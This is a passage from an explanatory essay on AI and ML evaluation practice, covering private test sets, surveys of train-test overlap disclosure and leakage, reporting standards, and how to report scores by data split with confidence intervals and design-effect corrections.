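OpenAI and the writer on LessWrong could find these faults because the tasks were public. The main objection to private test sets is that outsiders can't make such checks and have to trust the operator that the questions are sound, the grading works and nobody has had special access. With FrontierMath, for example, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and when it first did so, it didn't mention OpenAI's access to the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement. Epoch still can't show the commissioned problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written consent. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

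The operators have answered parts of this objection. Epoch now promises to disclose funding and access agreements from the start. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try every game and kept only games that at least two of them solved completely, which is good evidence that the private games are solvable. Scale had engineers check the environments and tests for all three sets, but the public set still contained many broken tasks. Since the audit, Scale has released a second version with 642 validated public tasks, according to Morph.

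Operators can also reply that public scores are hard to verify too. In September 2026, a team asked Scale not to publish the team's result of 570 out of 731 public tasks (78%). Outsiders would have seen only the score if the team had not explained that it had written seven of its solutions after earlier failures on the same tasks, and that 371 of its entries contained traces matching later versions of the projects or their public tests.

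An outsider can learn something about a private set by auditing the public one if the operator built both in the same way. ARC Prize made its private games different from its public ones. This makes it harder to train for the private games, but it also means that an outsider can infer little about them from finding flaws, or no flaws, in the public games. The same is true of Scale's commercial set.

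Kaggle avoids this trade-off by dividing one test set at random. Among the newer benchmarks, the nearest equivalent is Scale's held-out set, which Scale built to check for overfitting to the public set. Its 858 tasks mirror the public ones but come from different projects. If Scale published the same model's scores on both sets, with the same harness and turn limit, the comparison would be much cleaner than the commercial set allows, but Scale says it will not put the held-out results on its public leaderboards.

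## Surveys of what authors and developers disclose

Readers can compare scores on training and held-out examples only if someone publishes those scores, or enough detail about the training data to work them out. Several surveys have checked how often developers and researchers do this, and whether their evidence supports their claims.

### Overlap between training data and test sets

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined 30 language model developers. For each, they took the latest flagship model with benchmark results published before September 2024. They read the developer's papers and web pages, searched for words such as "contamination" and "overlap", and gave a score of 1 or 0. A developer scored 1 if it had either released its training data, so that outsiders could measure the overlap, or published an overlap figure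 for its test sets and clearly described how it got that figure. The researchers wrote to every developer that scored 0 and invited it to object or supply more information.

Nine developers scored 1. AI2, EleutherAI, Together AI and BigCode had released their training data, while OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple had published an analysis. Of the other 21, Google had given too little detail about its method and the rest had published no analysis. The paper's abstract describes three more models whose developers supplied information when asked, but its later discussion includes those three in the nine. If the later discussion is right, only six developers had disclosed enough before the researchers contacted them.

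A score of 1 is easy to earn, because Zhang and colleagues did not judge the quality of anyone's method. They gave GPT-4 a 1 but also use it as a cautionary example. OpenAI had reported strong results on programming problems from the website Codeforces and said there was no contamination. Others later found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones.

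Readers also can't tell from an overlap figure how a model does on unseen questions. Suppose *HRM-Text* had reported only that 38% of the DROP questions were not clean and that its model scored 82.3% overall. By the same algebra that gives a floor for a held-out score, the model could have scored anywhere from 71% to 100% on the clean questions. *HRM-Text* does report a score for each group, and the model scored 81.1% on the clean questions.

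*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including a new one for measuring and disclosing train-test overlap. No company did so adequately, including IBM, which scored 95 overall. The 13 included OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, all of which had scored 1 in the earlier survey. Their disclosure may have worsened with newer models, or the new indicator may be stricter. Twelve of the 13 companies were in both surveys, but the criteria differed, so the two results can't show a trend.

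The closest evidence from 2026 is an audit in *Benchmark Contamination*, which covers 38 documents, including developers' system cards (the reports they publish with new models), benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Two coders took the first capability score in the body of each document and recorded how fully the document explained it. Two of the documents (5%) fully addressed whether test items had been in the training data, and 21% addressed it at least in part. More of them (39%) gave scores for subgroups of test items, but a subgroup could be a school subject or a type of disease. Probably few of the documents gave separate scores for items that had been in the training data and items that had not.

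The 39% is also uncertain. The coders gave the same rating for subgroup reporting on only 45% of the documents used to measure agreement. Their weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.18. When one coder rated some documents twice, the kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.84. An author who had not coded any documents settled the disagreements before the team calculated the percentages.

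System cards disclosed the least of the three kinds of document. *Benchmark Contamination* attributes this to limited space, since one card may cover dozens of evaluations. Limited space is a fair reason to omit a full account of each method, but a second score takes up very little room, and evaluators often calculate subgroup scores anyway.

### Leakage in scientific papers

Many scientists who fit their own models fail to keep the two splits apart, though this should be easier for them than for developers of language models because they usually have access to both. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields. Leakage is a relationship between inputs and outcomes that exists only because of how someone collected, sampled or prepared the data. They found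 22 such reviews in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers when they updated it in May 2024.

They distinguish eight kinds of leakage, which affect the reported "test" score in different ways.

| Kind of leakage | Example | What the reported "test" score measures |
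|---|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score a model on the examples used to fit it | Training performance |
| Duplicates | The same case is in both splits | A mixture of seen and unseen examples |
| Preparing all the data together | Researchers copy rare cases to balance the data, then split it | Often the same mixture, because copies end up in both splits |
| Choosing input variables on all the data | Researchers keep the variables that best predict the outcome in both splits | Performance on examples that helped to shape the model |
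| Related examples in both splits | Different tissue images from one patient are in both | Performance on new images of familiar patients |
| Illegitimate variables | A model predicts high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs | Performance with the answer nearly given away |
| Test data older than training data | A model that should forecast events has trained on later ones | Performance with knowledge of the future |
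| Unrepresentative test set | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism | Performance on easier cases |

With no test set, the reported score is a training score. Duplicates and copied cases make it a pooled score, as reworded training questions did in the test sets that Lewis and colleagues re-scored. Choosing variables on all the data has the same effect as choosing the restaurant classifier's 500 words before splitting the sentences. Publishing a score for each split would not reveal the last three kinds, because they can inflate a model's score even if it has never seen any of the test examples.

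The most basic error, having no train-test split, is common. It appears among the errors for 14 of the 41 reviews on Princeton University's list. In medicine, a 2012 review found it in 27 of 71 papers, and a 2023 review found it in 27 of 65.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe their total of 648 papers as a lower bound. They did not draw a representative sample, so the total does not estimate how often leakage occurs in science. Different fields use different names for the same errors, which makes reviews hard to find. Most reviewers also read only the papers, and the code may contain further errors. But people may be more likely to review a field when they already suspect a problem. One review of legal research contributes 156 of the 648 papers.

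### Claims in interpretability papers

For interpretability, the nearest equivalent is a survey of how authors word their claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the internal workings of models. They placed both the method and the claim on a three-step ladder:

1. Observational methods, such as probes, can show that a quantity in the model goes along with some property or behaviour.
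2. Interventional methods, such as replacing an activation, can show that changing the quantity changes the behaviour.
3. Counterfactual methods address what would have happened on a particular input, or whether a component is necessary or unique.

The gap score is the claim's step minus the method's step, or zero if the claim is no stronger than the method. If a researcher trains a probe to read a word's grammatical number and writes that the model "encodes" number, the method is on step 1 and the claim is on step 3, so the gap is 2. If she replaces some activations instead, the method is on step 2. Calling the components she found "the circuit" puts the claim on step 3, because "the" suggests that there is no other, so the gap is 1.

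In the main analysis, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 rated the claims under human supervision. Of the 185 claims it could score, 53.5% had a gap above zero (95% interval: 44% to 63%). Most of these gaps were one step. When the researchers excluded gaps that rested only on a conventional verb or the word "the", the figure fell to 47.0%.

The researchers then gave the same claims and instructions to seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9%, almost 12 percentage points fewer than in the supervised analysis. Agreement on the gap score, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers had set 0.6 in advance as the standard for substantial agreement on each of the two ratings behind the score. The ratings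 of methods met it at 0.66, but the ratings of claims fell short at 0.56. These figures may overstate how reliable the ratings are, because models trained on similar text can share the same mistakes.

The survey's result depends heavily on what people mean by a few common verbs. The instructions to the raters put "encodes" on the top step, but a checklist for authors in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim on the lowest step. By the checklist's standard, the probe example above would have no gap. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the property. They warn against citing their result as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy, and I think they're right. The survey is better evidence that a reader can't tell from the wording how strong a claim is.

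Joshi and colleagues also list generalising from a single distribution as a common pattern, but their gap score doesn't measure it. If a researcher removes components, tests the model only on sentences about giving, and writes that the components affect how it keeps track of people, both method and claim are on step 2 and the gap is zero. The survey therefore doesn't estimate how often authors make this mistake or how many tested their explanations on held-out examples. The checklist addresses the problem by having authors state what a finding applies to "and not beyond", and which templates and random starting points they varied.

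### What reporting standards require

Several standards cover how authors should describe their splits. *Checklist for reporting ML-based science* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues) presents REFORMS, which applies to any scientific claim that relies on machine learning. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is for medical prediction models, and the NeurIPS checklist accompanies submissions to a large machine-learning conference. For benchmark results, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared record format, and *Benchmark Contamination* offers a form to accompany each published score.

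| Standard | What authors describe | Scores by split |
|---|---|---|
| REFORMS | The population the claim is about and the data used for training and evaluation | Not required |
| TRIPOD+AI | How they divided the data between developing and evaluating the model | Performance with confidence intervals, but not necessarily for both splits |
| NeurIPS checklist | The data splits and how they chose the model's settings | Not required |
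| *Evaluation Cards* | Splits and holdouts, among many optional items | Not required |
| Form in *Benchmark Contamination* | Precautions against five kinds of contamination | A score, a number of items and an interval for each subgroup, or a reason for giving only a total |

None of these standards requires a training score beside every held-out score. TRIPOD+AI has the most useful vocabulary because it distinguishes apparent performance, measured on the data used to develop a model, from performance in validation. But a study with a held-out set can comply by reporting only the held-out result.

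*Evaluation Cards* uses "split" differently, to mean a subcategory of a benchmark, such as the algebra problems in MATH. A record can therefore list the split for every score without indicating whether the model trained on any of the examples.

The form in *Benchmark Contamination* comes closest to requiring separate scores. The person filling it in chooses the subgroups and could choose training and held-out examples, but the form doesn't require it. The form also accepts "unknown" as an answer about contamination, so an outsider testing a commercial model can complete it honestly. Zhang and colleagues instead put the responsibility on developers, who can search their own training data.

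A stricter standard might not work better. Reuel and colleagues made every field optional because people have rarely adopted reporting forms that take a lot of work. Their system collects what others have already published, and for the median benchmark it found only 10.7% of the information it looks for. Authors who already leave out so much seem unlikely to fill in an optional field about holdouts. Requiring one extra number might be a reasonable compromise, since it would take much less work than a long form.

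### Whether disclosure changes conclusions

These surveys count what people disclose or get wrong, but they don't show how often a fuller report would change a paper's conclusion. A paper with leakage may still reach the right conclusion, according to Princeton University's list. To measure how often conclusions change, someone would have to take a representative sample of papers, obtain or recompute the scores for each split, and count how many rankings or main claims changed.

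Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found leakage in all four that claimed complex machine-learning models were better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models no longer did substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four.

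The correction changed the conclusions, but it required the data and code, because readers could not have found any of these errors from the papers alone. Each paper already reported a test score, and adding a training score would not have revealed that the test data had leaked. If anything, leakage makes the gap between the two scores look smaller.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose "model info sheets", in which authors answer 21 questions and argue that each kind of leakage is absent. They say that these sheets would have exposed the errors in all four papers. This is plausible, because an author who has to explain how she filled in missing values may notice that she used the test data. But Kapoor and Narayanan already knew what the errors were when they said this. A stronger test would be to give the sheets to authors whose errors nobody has found yet and count how many errors those authors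 find.

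## How to lay out results by split

A report of results by split needs only a small table and a few sentences. Suppose a researcher tests a new interpretability method on sentences where one of two named people gives the other something, like the earlier sentence about Juana and Kristi. Her method fits a map to a language model's activations, and she uses it to swap the part that should record which person is giving. Guessing between the two names would succeed about half the time, as in the earlier experiment.

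The map succeeds on 760 of the 800 swaps she used to fit it (95%). It succeeds on 180 of 200 new sentences with the same names (90%), and on 110 of 200 sentences with names that never appear in the training split (55%). As a baseline, she fits the same kind of map to a copy of the model with random parameters, which can't do the task.

### From a summary to a table

If she summarised all this as "Our method correctly predicts 87.5% of 1,200 swaps, 13 points more than the baseline," both numbers would be correct, but readers would probably conclude that the method works on sentences of this kind. They couldn't tell that it does little better than guessing when the names are new. Pooling only the two held-out splits into a "held-out score" of 72.5% would be less misleading, but it would still average a good result with a failure.

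A table with a row for each split is much more informative:

| Split | What is new in it | Items | Score | 95% interval | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, new names | Sentences and names | 200 | 55% | 48% to 62% | 52% |
| Held-out, familiar names | Sentences only | 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% | 75% |
| Training | Nothing | 800 | 95% | 93% to 96% | 80% |

The score on new names is 40 points below the training score, give or take 7, so chance can't explain the gap. The middle row shows that new sentences lower the score by 5 points and new names lower it by another 35, so the problem is mainly the names.

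The baseline column also shows that the map scores 75% on familiar names even in a model that can't do the task, so much of the 90% may come from the map's flexibility. On new names, the method beats the baseline by 3 points, with a standard error of 5.

Below the table she could write: "Each item is one swap. We fitted the map on the training split. We chose the best of 32 layers using 100 other sentences with familiar names, on which that layer scored 93%. We ran the chosen map once on each held-out split."

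It helps to define what counts as an item. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a system card whose developers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and counted 4 prompts as failures. The 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and readers can't work out how many of the 1,640 responses were failures.

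### Which scores to give

The held-out score should come first in both the abstract and the table, because it estimates how well the method will do on examples not used to fit it. If there are several held-out splits, the researcher should lead with the score from the split that matches her claim. For a claim about how the model tracks givers in general, that score is the 55%.

The training score belongs beside the held-out score because it shows whether the method fitted its training examples, which was unclear in Dalton's experiment on carried digits. Researchers sometimes leave it out because it is so often 100%, and a perfect training score doesn't help to rank methods, since networks trained on random labels get one too. If every method in a table scores 100% in training, one sentence can replace the column.

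A pooled score should never appear alone, and it should come with its weights, because it depends on the sizes of the splits as well as on the method. An average is easier to defend when its weights come from the intended use. If 70% of the names in an application were familiar, a fair forecast for it would be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 55% = 79.5%. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, point out that even a plain average involves a choice, because it treats every task as equally important.

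A score over all the data is the right one when the examples are the whole population of interest. Suppose someone claims only that a circuit reproduces a model's answers to the 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and tests it on all 100. There are no unseen sums to generalize to, and the score has no sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives standard errors by assuming that the questions are drawn at random from a much larger "super-population", which isn't true here because the test covers the whole population.

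The arithmetic task in *MIB* comes close to this case, since it includes all pairs of one-digit and two-digit numbers. But each pair appears in only six of the many possible wordings, so a full-data score would cover all the sums but not all the wordings. The score also wouldn't show how a method reached it, since a lookup table with 100 answers would score 100% too. A researcher who claims to have found the rule the model follows should therefore still fit on some sums and test on the rest.

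### What to say about each split

The report should list everything the researcher used each split for, including fitting, choosing a layer, setting a threshold and discarding items the model got wrong. Any of these can raise a score, and without the list a reader can't tell whether a split labeled held-out was actually used for validation. The checklist from Reuel and colleagues also covers whether the splits overlap, what rules govern changes to items after the split, and how the benchmark's developers will protect and refresh the holdout.

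A researcher often doesn't know what was in a language model's training data. She should then report it as "unknown", so that readers don't assume "held-out" means the model never saw the examples. The rows of her table are still correct, because she knows which examples she used to fit her map. She can also report when she wrote the sentences and when the developer released the model. A model can't have trained on sentences written after its release, although it may have trained on similar ones.

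She should also say how often she consulted the held-out splits. Suppose she had designed 20 unrelated versions of the map in advance, each with a true score of 55% on the new names, then tested them all and reported the best. Luck would have raised the reported score by 6 to 7 points on average. Adjusting each version after seeing the last score could add more. The count relies on her keeping honest records, and on a public benchmark it leaves out whatever she learned from other people's published scores. The operator of a private test set can count the submissions itself.

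### Releasing results for each item

Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers release every system's recorded result on every item. Researchers who used cross-validation or tuned their settings should ideally report each run and each validation split separately. Other people can then regroup the items in ways the researchers did not consider. Lewis and colleagues, for instance, could separate repeated questions from new ones because they had published systems' individual answers. In an example from Burnell and colleagues, a face classifier was 90% accurate overall, but a breakdown showed that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

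Few researchers release results in this form. A 2018 analysis cited by Burnell and colleagues found that only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. The extra work brings little reward, and some researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish a follow-up first.

The file can have one row per item, giving its split, its group (such as the pair of names), the method's output and whether the output was correct. Software can then do much of the statistics. For example, the free program *evalci* (2026) computes intervals from a table of items and accounts for paired and grouped results.

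Per-item results are harder to publish for private test sets. Even without the text of the items, publishing whether each answer was right or wrong would be risky if entrants know the order of the items. When an item has two possible answers, an entrant who knows what her system answered and whether it was right also knows the correct answer. An operator could wait to publish the results until the set is retired, or give them only to auditors. Reuel and colleagues list representative samples and controlled access as alternatives to full release. Burnell and colleagues accept that privacy or practical constraints sometimes prevent release, but think it is possible in most cases.

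### Items that come in groups

The intervals in the table treat the items in a split as independent. But suppose the researcher made the 200 new-name sentences from only 20 pairs of names, with ten sentences per pair. If the map tends to succeed or fail on a whole pair at once, she learns less from ten sentences about one pair than from ten sentences about ten different pairs.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Kish in 1965:

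design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Here m is the number of items per group and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and the interval widens by roughly the square root of the design effect. For the 55% on new names, the results are:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% interval |
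|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 48% to 62% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 45% to 64% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 39% to 70% |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 34% to 74% |

These intervals are approximate because they come from putting the effective sample size into a formula meant for independent items. The 40-point gap is still far too large to be chance, since its interval widens only from ±7 points to about ±10 at ρ = 0.1 and ±16 at ρ = 0.5.

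The formula can also help the researcher decide what to collect next. With a ρ of 0.5, writing 100 sentences for each pair instead of ten would raise the effective sample only from 36 to 40. Adding 20 more pairs with ten sentences each would double the original 36.

The correction can be large. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, averages about 45 questions per rule. Models tended to get all of a rule's questions right or all of them wrong, with a ρ of about 0.9, so more than 5,000 questions were worth only about 130 independent ones. Correcting for this widens the interval for a score of 75% from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

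Miller uses a formula that doesn't need a separate estimate of ρ:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²)·Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of items, sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same group. If two items are both right or both wrong, their term in the sum is positive, which increases the standard error. On results from Anthropic's models, the corrected standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one for RACE-H, a reading benchmark. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 3.05 for DROP, which has many questions about each passage.

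The ratio for DROP casts doubt on an earlier result. The model in *HRM-Text* scored 3.1 points higher on DROP questions that were not clean than on clean ones. If the questions were independent, that difference would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. Tripling the standard error would make the difference only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. This check is rough because Miller's ratio comes from other models and the full test set, but it is a reason to ask for the corrected standard error.

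One correction factor may not suit every comparison on a benchmark. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, which has 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. The median design effect for the difference between two models was 1.88, but for one pair it was 31.5, because the difference between those two models came mostly from particular subjects. A ρ of less than 0.04 was enough to produce this, since the groups are so large. (With only 14 groups, the individual estimates are themselves uncertain.)

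Miller suggests printing the number of groups beside the number of items, so the researcher would write "200 swaps, 20 pairs of names". If a benchmark doesn't label its groups, she may be able to infer them from how similar the prompts are, as *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) does for several widely used benchmarks.

### Small held-out sets and many groups

Small splits need a different kind of interval. If a method succeeds on all 20 of its held-out items, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small benchmarks with known true scores. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or Wilson's interval, which dates from 1927 and is the one in the tables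 above:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²))/(1 + z²/n)

Here p is the score, n is the number of items and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 20 successes out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that Miller's formula for grouped items gives intervals that are too narrow on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups worked at every size they tried, so it would be the safest choice for 20 pairs of names.

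Even a small held-out set can reveal a large failure. Researchers may object that held-out items are hard to produce, so the sets will often be too small to be useful. The colour task in *MIB*, for example, has 260 questions across all four splits. But with just 20 independent items, a score of 55% has an interval from 34% to 74%, which is enough to show that the method works less well on new names than on familiar ones.

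Miller calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 969 independent questions, under assumptions he considers reasonable. With 200 questions, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 6.6 points. If a model's answers vary between attempts, asking each question several times makes smaller differences detectable. In an example with 198 questions and more variable answers, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

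The researcher could also cross-validate by name, holding out a different fifth of the names each time. This requires five fits but no new data.

Dividing the results into many groups creates the opposite problem, since some groups will look unusual by chance. If she tested 20 independent groups at the usual 5% level and none really differed, she would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Burnell and colleagues advise using a large and varied set of items, correcting for the number of comparisons, and naming the important features in advance where possible. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, which for 20 groups means intervals of about three standard errors each way instead of two. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends reporting results separately for groups and pre-registering studies, which means publishing the plan before running the study.

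The objection hardly applies to the table above, because the researcher chose its three rows before seeing any scores. If she later notices that the map fails on long names, she can report that as a guess and test it on new sentences.

### Reading the scores together

When the training and held-out scores are both high, the researcher should check whether the result is misleading. The held-out items may be too similar to the training items, so she should test new names, new templates or both. She should also run the method on a random model or a control task, in case the map is flexible enough to do well on either. If she has consulted the held-out split many times, she needs fresh items, as did the analyst in Dwork and colleagues' simulation.

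A high training score with a low held-out score, as in the example, suggests memorisation, but the new items may be harder. The researcher can first check that the model itself completes the new-name sentences correctly without any swap. If it doesn't, no map could do well on them. She can then fit on the new names and test on the old ones. If the map fits the new names well but fails on the old ones, difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Fitting on twice as many names would show whether more data helps. If the score on new names stays near 55%, the map may be too flexible, or the model may not store the giver in the way she proposed.

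If both scores are low, the method has probably failed to fit, even if the gap between them is small. A quick test is to fit it on ten items. A flexible method that can't fit ten items probably has a bug or a poor optimisation setting. If it can, the researcher could try it on a model with a known circuit, such as one from InterpBench. Success there would suggest that the method works and that the researcher has the wrong layer or the wrong idea about the original model.

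Sometimes the held-out score is higher than the training score. This can easily happen by chance when the two are close, so she should first compute the standard error of the gap. If the map scored 80% on 800 training items and 88% on 200 held-out ones, the gap would be three standard errors and would need another explanation. The program may have recorded the training score during fitting, while the map was still improving, so she should score both splits again with the finished map. The held-out items may also be easier, as the new classes were for CLIP, in which case the baseline should do better on them too. If neither explanation holds, she should check whether she chose the map by its held-out score or used some of the held-out items to fit it.
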